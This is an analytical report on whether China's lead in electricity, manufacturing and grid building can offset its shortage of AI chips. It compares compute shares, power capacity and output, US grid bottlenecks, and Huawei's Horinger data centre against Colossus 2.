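# China's strengths in energy, manufacturing, robots and talent, and whether they can offset its shortage of AI chips

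## The compute lag and the ways it might be offset

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence. The United States has most of the world's AI chips and builds the most capable models. China generates more than twice as much electricity, manufactures more goods, installs most of the world's new factory robots and trains a very large number of engineers. Some executives, investors and analysts think these strengths could let China gain more economic, industrial and military power from AI than the United States does, even with far fewer chips and somewhat weaker models. Others think the American advantage in chips will outweigh China's strengths.

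### What compute is

Compute is the processing power used to build and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. During training, these chips adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs are good, which can take months. During inference, they run the finished model each time a person asks it something or a machine needs an instruction. A developer trains each model more or less once, but the chip time needed for inference grows roughly in proportion to the number of queries.

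A country short of chips has trouble both building a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) and running it for many users (inference). The economists Guo and Xu (2026) stress the second problem in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, arguing that a Chinese company that wants users around the world has to scale up inference, but export controls limit the chips it can use.

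Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. The unit ignores memory and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does, so it can overstate the performance of a chip that is weak in either.

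### How far behind China is

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI tracks AI chips across borders using customs records and production data.

Most other published figures measure something different. The often-quoted shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts chips by owner and puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of those is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30%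 by 2030*, quotes a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who put China's share much higher, at 21%, and the US share at 46%. Those are shares of "computing capacity", which can include ordinary servers, so they are a poor guide to AI chips.

A chip's location does not determine whose models it runs. Chinese labs rent chips as well as buy them, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that Chinese models can spread by running on American chips and cloud services.

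The gap in models is much narrower. By Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Seven months still looks about right at the end of 2026. Dan Wang, who writes on China for the Hoover Institution, gives a range of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. DeepSeek's own paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, put the gap at three to six months.

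Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) goes further, saying that the distance between the top models "has closed almost completely". That claim rests on benchmark scores from 2025, and the report warns that benchmarks are becoming less reliable. A constant gap in months can also hide a growing gap in ability if progress speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed that the strongest Chinese model of summer 2026 was six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

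China stays within seven months with a seventh of the compute partly through imitation. Wang mentions distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and work on more efficient algorithms. Training one good model also takes only a fraction of a country's chips, so the lag affects the quality of China's best model less than the number of copies China can run at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made much the same argument. It expected Chinese models to draw level within the year and held that total compute would still drive economic transformation. Chinese models did not draw level, but the argument about total compute did not depend on their doing so.

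### The claim and the people who reject it

The strongest case for China is that a better model gives only a short-lived advantage, because a lagging lab can reproduce a leading lab's work within months. The lasting advantage comes from everything a country can connect its models to: power stations, factories, robots, engineers, and firms and officials willing to use AI. These take years or decades to build, and China already has more of them. On this argument, China can get more out of a slightly older model than the United States gets out of the newest one.

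Few people defend the whole of this argument, but several defend part of it. The best-known to do so on electricity are Elon Musk and OpenAI. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports Musk's prediction that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because it adds generating capacity much faster. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that the United States cannot keep its lead while an "electron gap" with China persists. Both have an interest in the matter, because Musk's xAI and OpenAI need power for their own data centres. OpenAI gave its warning while urging Washington to build power plants faster.

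The other part of the case concerns deployment. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as competing in areas other than the frontier, both because they lack resources and because Beijing's policy steers them that way. Gordon (2026) interviewed two strategists at the investment bank Jefferies for *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race*. One had cut the bank's exposure to American technology shares, citing share valuations, China's wider adoption of AI and its power generation. The other expects a Chinese boom in cheap applications that run on open-source models and cheap electricity.

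Wang stated the claim most fully, as a view he used to hold. He thought compute was China's one big constraint, and that if China ever removed it, the country would have almost every other advantage. On this view, the other strengths help only once China has the chips. The stronger claim, that they help even without the chips, is the one that needs testing. Wang has since moved away from even the weaker claim. He writes that the compute gap keeps widening, Chinese chips are at least a decade from matching the best American ones, technology entrepreneurs fear their own government, and the domestic economy is weak.

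*Why America Wins*, from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, most flatly rejects the idea that China can offset its compute lag. It grants China's talent and "big infrastructure advantage" but concludes that "it all comes down to compute". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the reasoning. As AI learns to do the work of employees, chips can supply labour. He puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one, a little above Epoch AI's shares, and so expects the United States to be able to field about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. He regards nine as a minimum, because the ratio rises if both countries use the same amount of compute for research. If China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, the United States, with nine units, can match that half unit and keep 8.5 for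 everything else, against China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one.

This argument is hard to rebut if the number of AI workers is the main limit on output. But if AI workers need machines, materials and electricity to change anything outside a computer, each extra one adds less than the one before, and a country with more factories gets more from each one it runs. Most of the disagreement is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

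Guo and Xu object on different grounds. They doubt that China's strengths will lead to growth at all, because its economy suffers from weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices, whereas high American wages give firms a reason to automate. They also claim that no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism. Imperial Germany and Meiji Japan seem to be counterexamples, but the argument about demand doesn't depend on this claim.

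The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the US lead in building data centres "fragile", because grid capacity is becoming scarcer, permitting rules stricter and political opposition stronger.

### Three routes from a strength to an offset

"Real-world power" covers income, industrial output, weapons production, and leverage, meaning the ability to hurt other countries by withholding something they need. A country can lead in one and trail in another. China is far behind in income from selling AI. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. That figure doesn't measure how many drones either country could build in a war.

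A strength such as cheap power or a large robot industry can make up for missing chips in three ways.

The strength may help China obtain or run **more compute**. Electricity is the usual example. According to Gordon, Baidu's finance chief told a Jefferies conference that power can make up about 35% of the cost of inference. By a rough calculation, free electricity would then let the same budget buy about one and a half times as much inference (1 ÷ 0.65). That would be useful but far short of sevenfold, and it assumes that there are more chips to buy. Abundant power could help more than low prices alone if it let China run large numbers of less efficient chips, such as Huawei's.

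**Faster diffusion.** Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use. If Chinese firms, hospitals and ministries adopt AI sooner, China may get more value from each chip. Tencent, for example, could offer AI agents through WeChat, its app for messaging, payments and much else, which has more than 1.3 billion monthly users. But every one of those users would need inference, the computation involved in running a trained model, which also requires chips.

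**China could get more physical output from the same AI.** Baidu's robotaxis are an example. Baidu's finance chief says cost has forced American developers to choose between cameras and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance), while Chinese manufacturing makes both affordable. He says the taxis can charge one yuan, about 15 US cents, per mile in Wuhan and still break even. The service can be cheaper even if the driving software is no better. The extreme case is an industrial explosion, a hypothetical period of very fast growth in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots.

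If the benefits of AI rose in proportion to compute, China would need to get seven times as much from each unit of compute to match the United States. The benefits probably rise more slowly. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold edge in compute over a Chinese counterpart makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same relationship held for whole economies, a sevenfold edge in compute would bring about 2.6 times the benefit, a gap that cheaper machines and quicker adoption might plausibly cover. But his estimate is for research, and there is no comparable one for factories or armies.

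### Measuring electricity

Comparisons of electricity supply often confuse capacity with generation. Capacity is the most power that plants can deliver at one moment, measured in gigawatts. Generation is the energy they deliver over a period, measured in terawatt-hours. A plant's capacity factor is its actual generation as a share of what it would generate at full capacity all the time.

A country that builds mostly solar can look much stronger in new capacity than in new generation, because solar farms generate nothing at night and run below their peak for much of the day. A 1-gigawatt plant running at full output all year would generate 8.76 terawatt-hours. A solar farm of that size with a capacity factor of 15% generates about 1.3 terawatt-hours, while a nuclear plant at 90% generates about 7.9. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt day and night would need the yearly output of almost seven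 such solar farms, plus storage, or a little more than one such nuclear plant.

Electricity use is also a poor measure of compute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* gives estimates of data centre electricity use in 2024 of 140 terawatt-hours in China and 184 to 231 in the United States, a much smaller gap than in AI chips. China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Yew and Wen, so its data centres use little more than 1% of its supply. At least at the national level, a shortage of electricity is not what limits Chinese AI today.

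### Three questions to ask of any strength

The first question is whether the advantage is real. A large number may measure the wrong thing, such as generating capacity when steady generation is needed, or it may reflect a lead that other countries could close quickly.

Even a great strength offsets China's shortage of AI chips only if it gives the country more compute, wider use of AI or more output from the AI it has.

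Finally, the compute lag also limits any strength that itself depends on AI chips. A battery factory can expand without more of them, but giving every civil servant an AI assistant requires chips to process each request, and a general-purpose robot needs a model trained on such chips before it can do much.

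## The power plants China added in 2025

OpenAI warns of an "electron gap" between the US and China, and the gap is widest in new power plants. *China's Power Buildout Is Leaving the US Behind*, a note from the American investment firm Apollo, puts China's new capacity in 2025 at roughly 550 gigawatts, close to ten times the American figure. Whether this capacity leads to more AI depends on how much of it is usable and whether power is what limits AI in either country.

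### What each country built

China's National Energy Administration, the government regulator, counted 543 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025, according to AFP's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Solar made up 315 gigawatts, wind 119, and coal and gas about 93. The remaining 16 or so were mainly hydropower and nuclear. The China Electricity Council, the industry's association, later reported a total of 550 in its annual report, translated in Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026) (the title gets the council's name wrong). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counted 53 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States, the most in any year since 2002. Solar made up 27.2 of those and batteries 15, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Most of the rest was wind and gas.

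These totals don't cover the same things. The American total includes batteries, which don't generate electricity and use more to charge than they give back, as EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* explains. The Chinese total excludes batteries, and the council lists about 62 gigawatts of new storage separately. The American total also omits small rooftop solar systems, which grew by about 6.3 gigawatts in 2025, according to the trade magazine North American Clean Energy. Without batteries and with small rooftop systems, the American total is about 45 gigawatts, and the ratio is closer to 12 to one than ten to one.

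The contrast with the United States is starkest for plants that can run at any hour. Electrek (2026), a news site using EIA data, reports that American gas capacity grew by 5.7 gigawatts and nuclear by 0.06, while coal shrank by 4.4. American fossil fuel and nuclear capacity together grew by less than 0.8 gigawatts. Mysteel's *NEA* (2026) reports that China's coal and gas capacity grew by 6.3% to 1,539 gigawatts, which works out at about 91 gigawatts in one year.

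At the end of 2025, China had 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity, three times the American 1,281. Its lead in electricity generated is smaller. *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the United States generated 4,430 terawatt-hours that year. China generated 10,600, or 2.4 times as much.

China is unlikely to keep adding capacity at its 2025 pace. Yew and Wen report that it plans to add 1,500 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. That is more than the European Union's total capacity, but it averages 300 gigawatts a year, little more than half of what China built in 2025. The council expects China to add about 400 gigawatts in 2026, while American developers plan to add 86, including 24 of batteries. If both forecasts hold, China will add between six and seven times as much generating capacity as the United States, a lower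 ratio than in 2025. One likely reason for China's 2025 peak is a reform that year which ended guaranteed prices for wind and solar power. *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), by the Chinese credit-rating agency Lianhe Ratings, describes the reform, and developers had good reason to finish their projects before it took effect.

### From capacity to output

Multiplying capacity by a capacity factor gives average output. Lianhe Ratings gives the hours that each type of Chinese plant would have had to run at full power to produce its 2025 output. For solar, this was 1,088 of the year's 8,760 hours, a capacity factor of 12.4%. The same calculation gives 22.6% for wind, 38.4% for hydropower, 47.3% for coal and gas, and 89.1% for nuclear. American capacity factors in 2024 were 23.4% for large solar farms, 34.3% for wind, 42.6% for coal, 59.7% for efficient gas plants and 92.3% for nuclear, according to EIA figures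 quoted by North American Clean Energy.

| New in 2025 | China: capacity (GW) | China: average output (GW) | US: capacity (GW) | US: average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 39 | 33.5 | 7.8 |
| Wind | 119 | 27 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Coal and gas | 93 | 44 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Hydropower, nuclear and other | 16 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 543 | 116 | 45.5 | 13.4 |

(The bottom Chinese row uses the factor for hydropower. If all 16 gigawatts were nuclear, the total would rise by about eight. The American solar row treats rooftops as if they did as well as solar farms, which flatters them a little.)

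The 543 gigawatts China added would deliver about 116 on average, almost four-fifths less than their full capacity. China's lead over the United States shrinks much less, from ten or 12 times as much capacity to about nine times as much average output, because the United States also built mostly solar. A gigawatt of solar yields nearly twice as much in the United States, but China built more than nine times as much solar and also added a large amount of coal power.

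The coal row is misleading. The Standard's *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years* (2026) reports that China's coal and gas plants generated 1% less electricity in 2025 than in 2024, their first fall in ten years. The new plants therefore added no electricity on balance, because older ones ran less, but they do allow China to generate more on a windless night.

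The gap is smaller when measured by actual generation. Chinese generation rose by 488 terawatt-hours in 2025, equal to an average of 56 gigawatts. American generation rose by 2.8%, which is about 121 terawatt-hours or 14 gigawatts, a quarter of the Chinese increase. This comparison understates what China could do, because plants generate only what customers use, and many of the new ones ran for only part of the year. The Chinese increase also fits the official account in Liao (2026), *去年全国风光发电量增长25%*, where the growth in renewable output (519 terawatt-hours) slightly exceeds the total growth in Chinese demand (516).

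Even the smallest of these numbers far exceeds what Chinese AI needs. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, at the consultancy Rystad Energy) counts 32 gigawatts of Chinese data centres at the end of 2025 and forecasts another 28 by 2030. Together they would use 289 terawatt-hours a year, more than double the 2025 level but only about 2.3% of national demand. The increase over five years, roughly 150 terawatt-hours, is less than a third of what China added in 2025 alone. *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* (Ma) cites a projection from the bank Macquarie that by 2030 China's AI industry will need power equal to 1% to 5% of what the country added in the past five years, compared with 50% to 70% for the United States.

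### How much spare power China has

A grid's reserve margin is its capacity beyond peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. David Fishman, who studies the Chinese power industry, says China's margin has never fallen below 80% to 100%, while American regional grids typically have 15% (quoted in Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*).

If all capacity is counted, China's reserve margin is even larger than Fishman claims. Demand peaked at 1,508 gigawatts in the summer of 2025, and capacity at the end of the year was 3,890 gigawatts, a margin of 158%. But 1,842 gigawatts of that is wind and solar, and a heatwave can push up demand on a still evening when neither produces much. Without them the margin is 36%, and only if every reservoir is full and every coal plant is working. The American margin of 15% includes only the capacity that planners expect to be available at the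 peak. The United States also appears to have plenty to spare if all its capacity is counted, about two and a half times its average generation.

Goldman Sachs has made a fairer comparison using "effective" spare capacity, which discounts plants that may not be available at peak demand. *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025) reports the bank's forecast that China will have about 400 gigawatts to spare by 2030, three times what all the world's data centres would then need. *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (Wallstreetcn, 2025) puts this at 25% of China's peak demand. The American margin on the same measure fell from 26% to 19% in five years, and by 2030 it could drop below 15%, the level at which grids become unreliable. China therefore has an advantage, but a much smaller one than the comparison of 100% with 15% suggests.

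Goldman's figure of 400 gigawatts of spare capacity in 2030 is doubtful. If that is 25% of peak demand, then peak demand in 2030 is 1,600 gigawatts. But the China Electricity Council expected a peak of 1,570 to 1,630 gigawatts in 2026, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). The council also expected the roughly 400 gigawatts of new plants in 2026 to add only about 100 gigawatts of dependable supply (Liao, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*), which is about as much as peak demand grows in a year. If peak demand keeps growing at that pace, it will reach 2,000 gigawatts by 2030 and use all the dependable supply that Goldman's numbers imply (1,600 plus 400). China could build more than Goldman expected. *Built to peak*, from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, counts 291 gigawatts of coal plants already under construction or with permits.

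The worldwide comparison is also out of date. Goldman's total for all data centres in 2030 was about 120 gigawatts. Zhao reports in *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本"* that Goldman has since raised its forecast for the United States alone from 83 to 108 gigawatts.

None of this matters very much for Chinese AI, because the 28 gigawatts of new data centres planned over five years equal only three or four months of growth in China's peak demand. Fishman says China could also fall back on idle coal plants, which he calls "not preferable" but "doable". Running the coal and gas fleet at 50% of capacity instead of 47% would yield another 41 gigawatts on average. That would be enough for all the planned data centres, except in the hottest hours of summer, when those plants are already busy.

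### How China builds so fast, and what it wastes

According to Murtaugh, power shortages in 2021 and 2022 set off the present boom. Over the five years to 2025, China's main power companies invested 4.7 trillion yuan, more than two and a half times as much as in the previous five years. Fishman says China builds quickly because planners decide what the country will need, the state directs money there before the demand exists, and everyone accepts that some projects will fail. American power projects depend on private investors, most of whom want a return within three to five years, but a large plant can take ten years to build and pay off. China's three state-owned grid companies accept thin margins. In 2025 they made a profit of 155 billion yuan on revenue of 4.95 trillion, about 3%.

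The same companies spent 640 billion yuan (about $90 billion) on the grid in 2025. Much of China's wind, sun and water is far from its big cities. About three-quarters of its hydropower resources, for instance, are in the west. Very high voltage makes it practical to carry the power across the country. Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, and this cuts the heat loss to a quarter because the loss rises with the square of the current. In 2025 a fifth of the electricity China used crossed a provincial border.

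Builders rarely have to wait for equipment, either. China is the world's largest producer of the transformers and switchgear that connect plants and data centres to a grid, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy* from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University.

Because China builds ahead of demand, some of its capacity stands idle. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22% of its electricity, by figures from China's State Council (2026). Most of that difference is due to weather and darkness, and part is due to curtailment, where grid operators turn away power that they cannot carry or sell. Solar plants ran 113 fewer hours in 2025 than in 2024 and wind farms 148 fewer, which Lianhe Ratings attributes partly to curtailment and to weaker wind and sunshine. The long-distance direct-current lines carried only about 52% of the power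 they could have. Some provinces in the southwest, centre and east still face tight supply in summer, so the surplus is often in the wrong place or comes at the wrong time.

Since May 2025, China has allowed a wind or solar farm to supply a single customer through a private line instead of the public grid, provided the customer uses at least 60% of the available output. Generally, no more than 20% may go to the public grid. New data centres in the national computing hubs must use a set share of green electricity, which makes them obvious customers for these lines.

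The other weakness is China's reliance on coal, which together with gas still produced about 60% of its electricity in 2025. Lauri Myllyvirta of CREA, quoted by AFP, expects the new coal and gas plants to lead to "plummeting utilisation" and warns that they could get in the way of clean energy. That is a serious problem for the climate and the plants' owners, but the spare capacity is closer to a benefit for data centres, which also need power at night.

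### Why American data centres wait for power

American utilities had little practice in any of this because demand for electricity in the United States grew by less than 1% a year for two decades, according to a July 2025 paper from Anthropic, which put the AI industry's needs at 50 gigawatts or more by 2028. A developer can now build a data centre in one to two years but may wait two to seven years for a connection to the grid. The International Energy Agency, cited by Yew and Wen, estimates that new transmission lines in rich countries take four to eight years. Transformers, some of which come from China, used to arrive 24 to 30 months after the order, according to NYU DRI, and now take four or five years. AEP Ohio, a utility, has stopped connecting new data centres because its grid cannot take the load.

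Some of the delay comes from how planners estimate peak demand. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that they assume every large customer will draw full power at the same moment. They then require new lines, substations and transformers for a peak that rarely happens.

Local opposition adds to the wait. Goldman's analysts count more than 300 local and regional moratoria on data centres, prompted mostly by worries about blackouts, bills, water, noise and heat. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a permit for the gas pipeline that was to supply a large data centre. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026) reports that Oracle, the cloud company, then warned the developer that it would delay its payments if the site did not open on time in 2028.

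Liu writes for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has good reason to emphasise American problems, but the most alarming forecast in the article comes from the American bank Morgan Stanley. The bank expects American data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to fall 70 gigawatts short. Gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear power at the sites themselves would reduce the shortfall to 33 gigawatts. Other American sources share the concern. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American compute, and Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports a warning from Goldman that the grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck in the country. However, the Carnegie Endowment observes that American data centre projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

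### Ways round the grid

In a December 2025 newsletter, four Epoch AI researchers asked whether "almost everyone" was wrong about America's AI power problem. They concluded that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", according to the summary on Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Improvised power sources make economic sense even when they are expensive. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that each quarter's delay to a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue, or $40 billion a year, according to Liu. Such a site would use at most 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $0.9 billion at an illustrative price of $100 per megawatt-hour. If improvised power cost twice as much, the owner would pay another $0.9 billion to avoid losing $40 billion. Huang sells the chips and may exaggerate, but even a quarter of his figure would far exceed the extra cost of power.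 Developers can afford almost any price for electricity, so the limit on their supply has to be physical or political.

The physical limits have proved less severe than they looked. Developers usually get around the grid by generating power on site, or "behind the meter". SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, agrees with the pessimists that the grid cannot add capacity fast enough, and sees on-site power as the only option left for the largest developers. It also found that the shortage of large gas turbines was far easier to overcome than many had feared, because makers of smaller engines and fuel cells supplied equipment instead. Elon Musk's xAI has installed eight generators in Mississippi that were originally aircraft engines. Goldman's analysts expect about 30 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030, enough to cover roughly a fifth of American data centre demand.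 They regard it as a stopgap, because the grid is cheaper and more reliable. Equipment is also limited. One big turbine maker expected to have sold half of its 2031 output by the end of 2026.

Batteries also help by letting a data centre run without the grid when power is short. Grids are short of power for only a few hours at a time, on the hottest and coldest days, so a data centre that can get through those hours on its own needs no new power station. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025), a paper from Goldman's own institute, estimates that the American grid has 76 to 126 gigawatts of slack for customers who can pause their demand at such times. Even the low end exceeds Morgan Stanley's figure of 70 gigawatts for the whole shortfall. A company can pause a training run or switch to batteries more easily than it can stop answering its customers, but the estimate still suggests that much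 of the American shortage comes from the rules for connecting to the grid.

The 2026 total for new American data centre power isn't known yet, and the evidence is mixed. *AI电力战决定胜负 中国2025新增容量近美10倍* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, puts growth in 2025 at 12 gigawatts. Developers planned another 12 for 2026, according to NYU DRI, but nearly half of that already faced delay or cancellation. If all the affected projects slipped into later years, a little over six gigawatts would open on time. But spending on data centre construction up to April was almost four times the level a year earlier. In early November one industry database listed 49.2 gigawatts in operation and 69.6 under construction. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. CFi.CN's report forecasts 92 gigawatts nationwide by the end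 of 2027, but growth would have to speed up greatly to reach that.

Even if the low figure of six gigawatts is right, the United States would still add slightly more data-centre capacity in a bad year than China plans to add in an average one. Rystad puts China's planned additions at 28 gigawatts over five years, or 5.6 a year, though its analysts say more projects may follow. If electricity were the deciding factor, China, with its surplus, would be building data centres much faster than the United States, with its queues for power, but so far it is not.

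Power shortages in the United States could still narrow the gap in compute. In the worst case of Morgan Stanley's forecast, 33 of the 97 gigawatts would still be missing in 2028, leaving the United States with about two-thirds of the compute it wanted. If compute in both countries would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the American lead over China would shrink from seven to one to a little under five to one. That is probably an upper limit on the effect, because American companies could install some of the chips they can't power at home in other countries, such as the Gulf states, which are trying to attract them with cheap energy. China's power surplus could narrow the gap further only if China used the extra electricity to partly make up for its worse chips, as Huawei is trying to do at its data centre in Horinger.

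## Huawei's data centre at Horinger: can electricity make up for weaker chips?

Huawei, the telecoms company that has become China's biggest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, a region with abundant coal, wind and sunshine. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, puts the site's computing capacity at about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has less compute even though Huawei had far more electricity available than SpaceX, which had to improvise a power supply for Colossus 2.

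### How Epoch AI estimated the site's compute

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof gives a rough idea of how much power the chips inside can draw. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images, identified the type, size and number of cooling units, and estimated how much heat they could remove. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so they almost certainly don't hold AI servers, which draw more than ten times the industry average power for the same space. That left four buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

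Three of the four buildings appear to be running. In one image the cooling fans have coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning, and another seems to show water vapour above a tower. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open in December. Its data page for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the three running buildings at 170 megawatts. This figure allows for empty racks, because only about 76% of the racks in the district are in use.

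Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from the site's power and from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They concluded that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 1.11 million for the American site.

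The 90% range for the Horinger figure is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the upper end is only 13% of the figure for Colossus 2. The central figure is plausible, since it means Huawei put about 11% of all the 910Cs it had sold into one flagship site. Cottier and Bye also searched for bigger Chinese sites and found only two that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger is roughly two years behind. It isn't catching up, since Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028, less than 8% of what Colossus 2 is expected to have in early 2027.

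The gap between the two sites is 14 to one, twice the gap between the two countries, which suggests that China's chips are spread across more, smaller data centres. Spreading chips out makes it harder to train the largest models but matters less for inference.

### Using more electricity to make up for weaker chips

A weak chip does the same arithmetic as a strong one, but more slowly, and developers can split the work of training or running a model among many chips. A company that can't buy strong chips can therefore use more weak ones, as long as the chips exchange data quickly enough. This uses more electricity per calculation, which China can supply more easily than the United States. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* summarises the trade-off: "China buys more electricity, America buys more density and efficiency."

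Huawei showed in 2025 that extra electricity can make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system, while Nvidia's comparable system of the time, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips. The power figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
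|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Compute (petaflops, 16-bit) | 300 | 180 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |
| Compute per chip (petaflops) | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Power per petaflop (kilowatts) | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Huawei's system was 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's but needed more than five times as many chips and 3.9 times as much power, so each calculation took 2.3 times as much electricity. The gap between the two data centres is similar. Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2, which uses 0.85. This second comparison is not independent of the first, because Epoch AI estimated the number of chips partly from their known efficiency. According to Epoch AI, AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a 2.5-fold gap amounts to a little under three years of progress.

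That gap is likely to grow. Huawei's chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does only about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and less than its own predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the chip because it can no longer rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made many of the 910C's processors, and because Chinese factories would turn out too many defective processors at a larger size. Epoch AI projects that the next building at Horinger, which will use the new chips, will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Meanwhile, Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

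Linking more chips also has limits. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei plans to ship a "SuperPoD" of up to 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, which is too many to connect in the same way, so it groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data travelling between distant chips has to share links that may be congested, so the system will do well only on work where most data moves between nearby chips.

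Some inference fits this description. Many large models consist of hundreds of "experts", only a few of which handle any given piece of text. Spreading the experts over many chips gives each chip less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are tiny. Training has gone less well. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's in maturity.

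### What cheap power saves

The money that cheap electricity saves the owner of a Chinese chip depends on how much electricity the chip uses. A 910C draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and storage. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, and data centres use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. With overheads of 30% and average use of 70%, the chip uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year (1.5 × 1.3 × 0.7 × 8,760).

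*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in The Strategist by an Australian defence think tank, compares solar prices across China. Small solar projects in the west sell power for as little as 0.19 yuan (2.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, while the price in some eastern regions is up to 0.43 yuan (6.4 cents). If a data centre could buy at these prices, the chip's electricity would cost about $340 a year in the west and $770 in the east, so the owner would save $430 by moving west.

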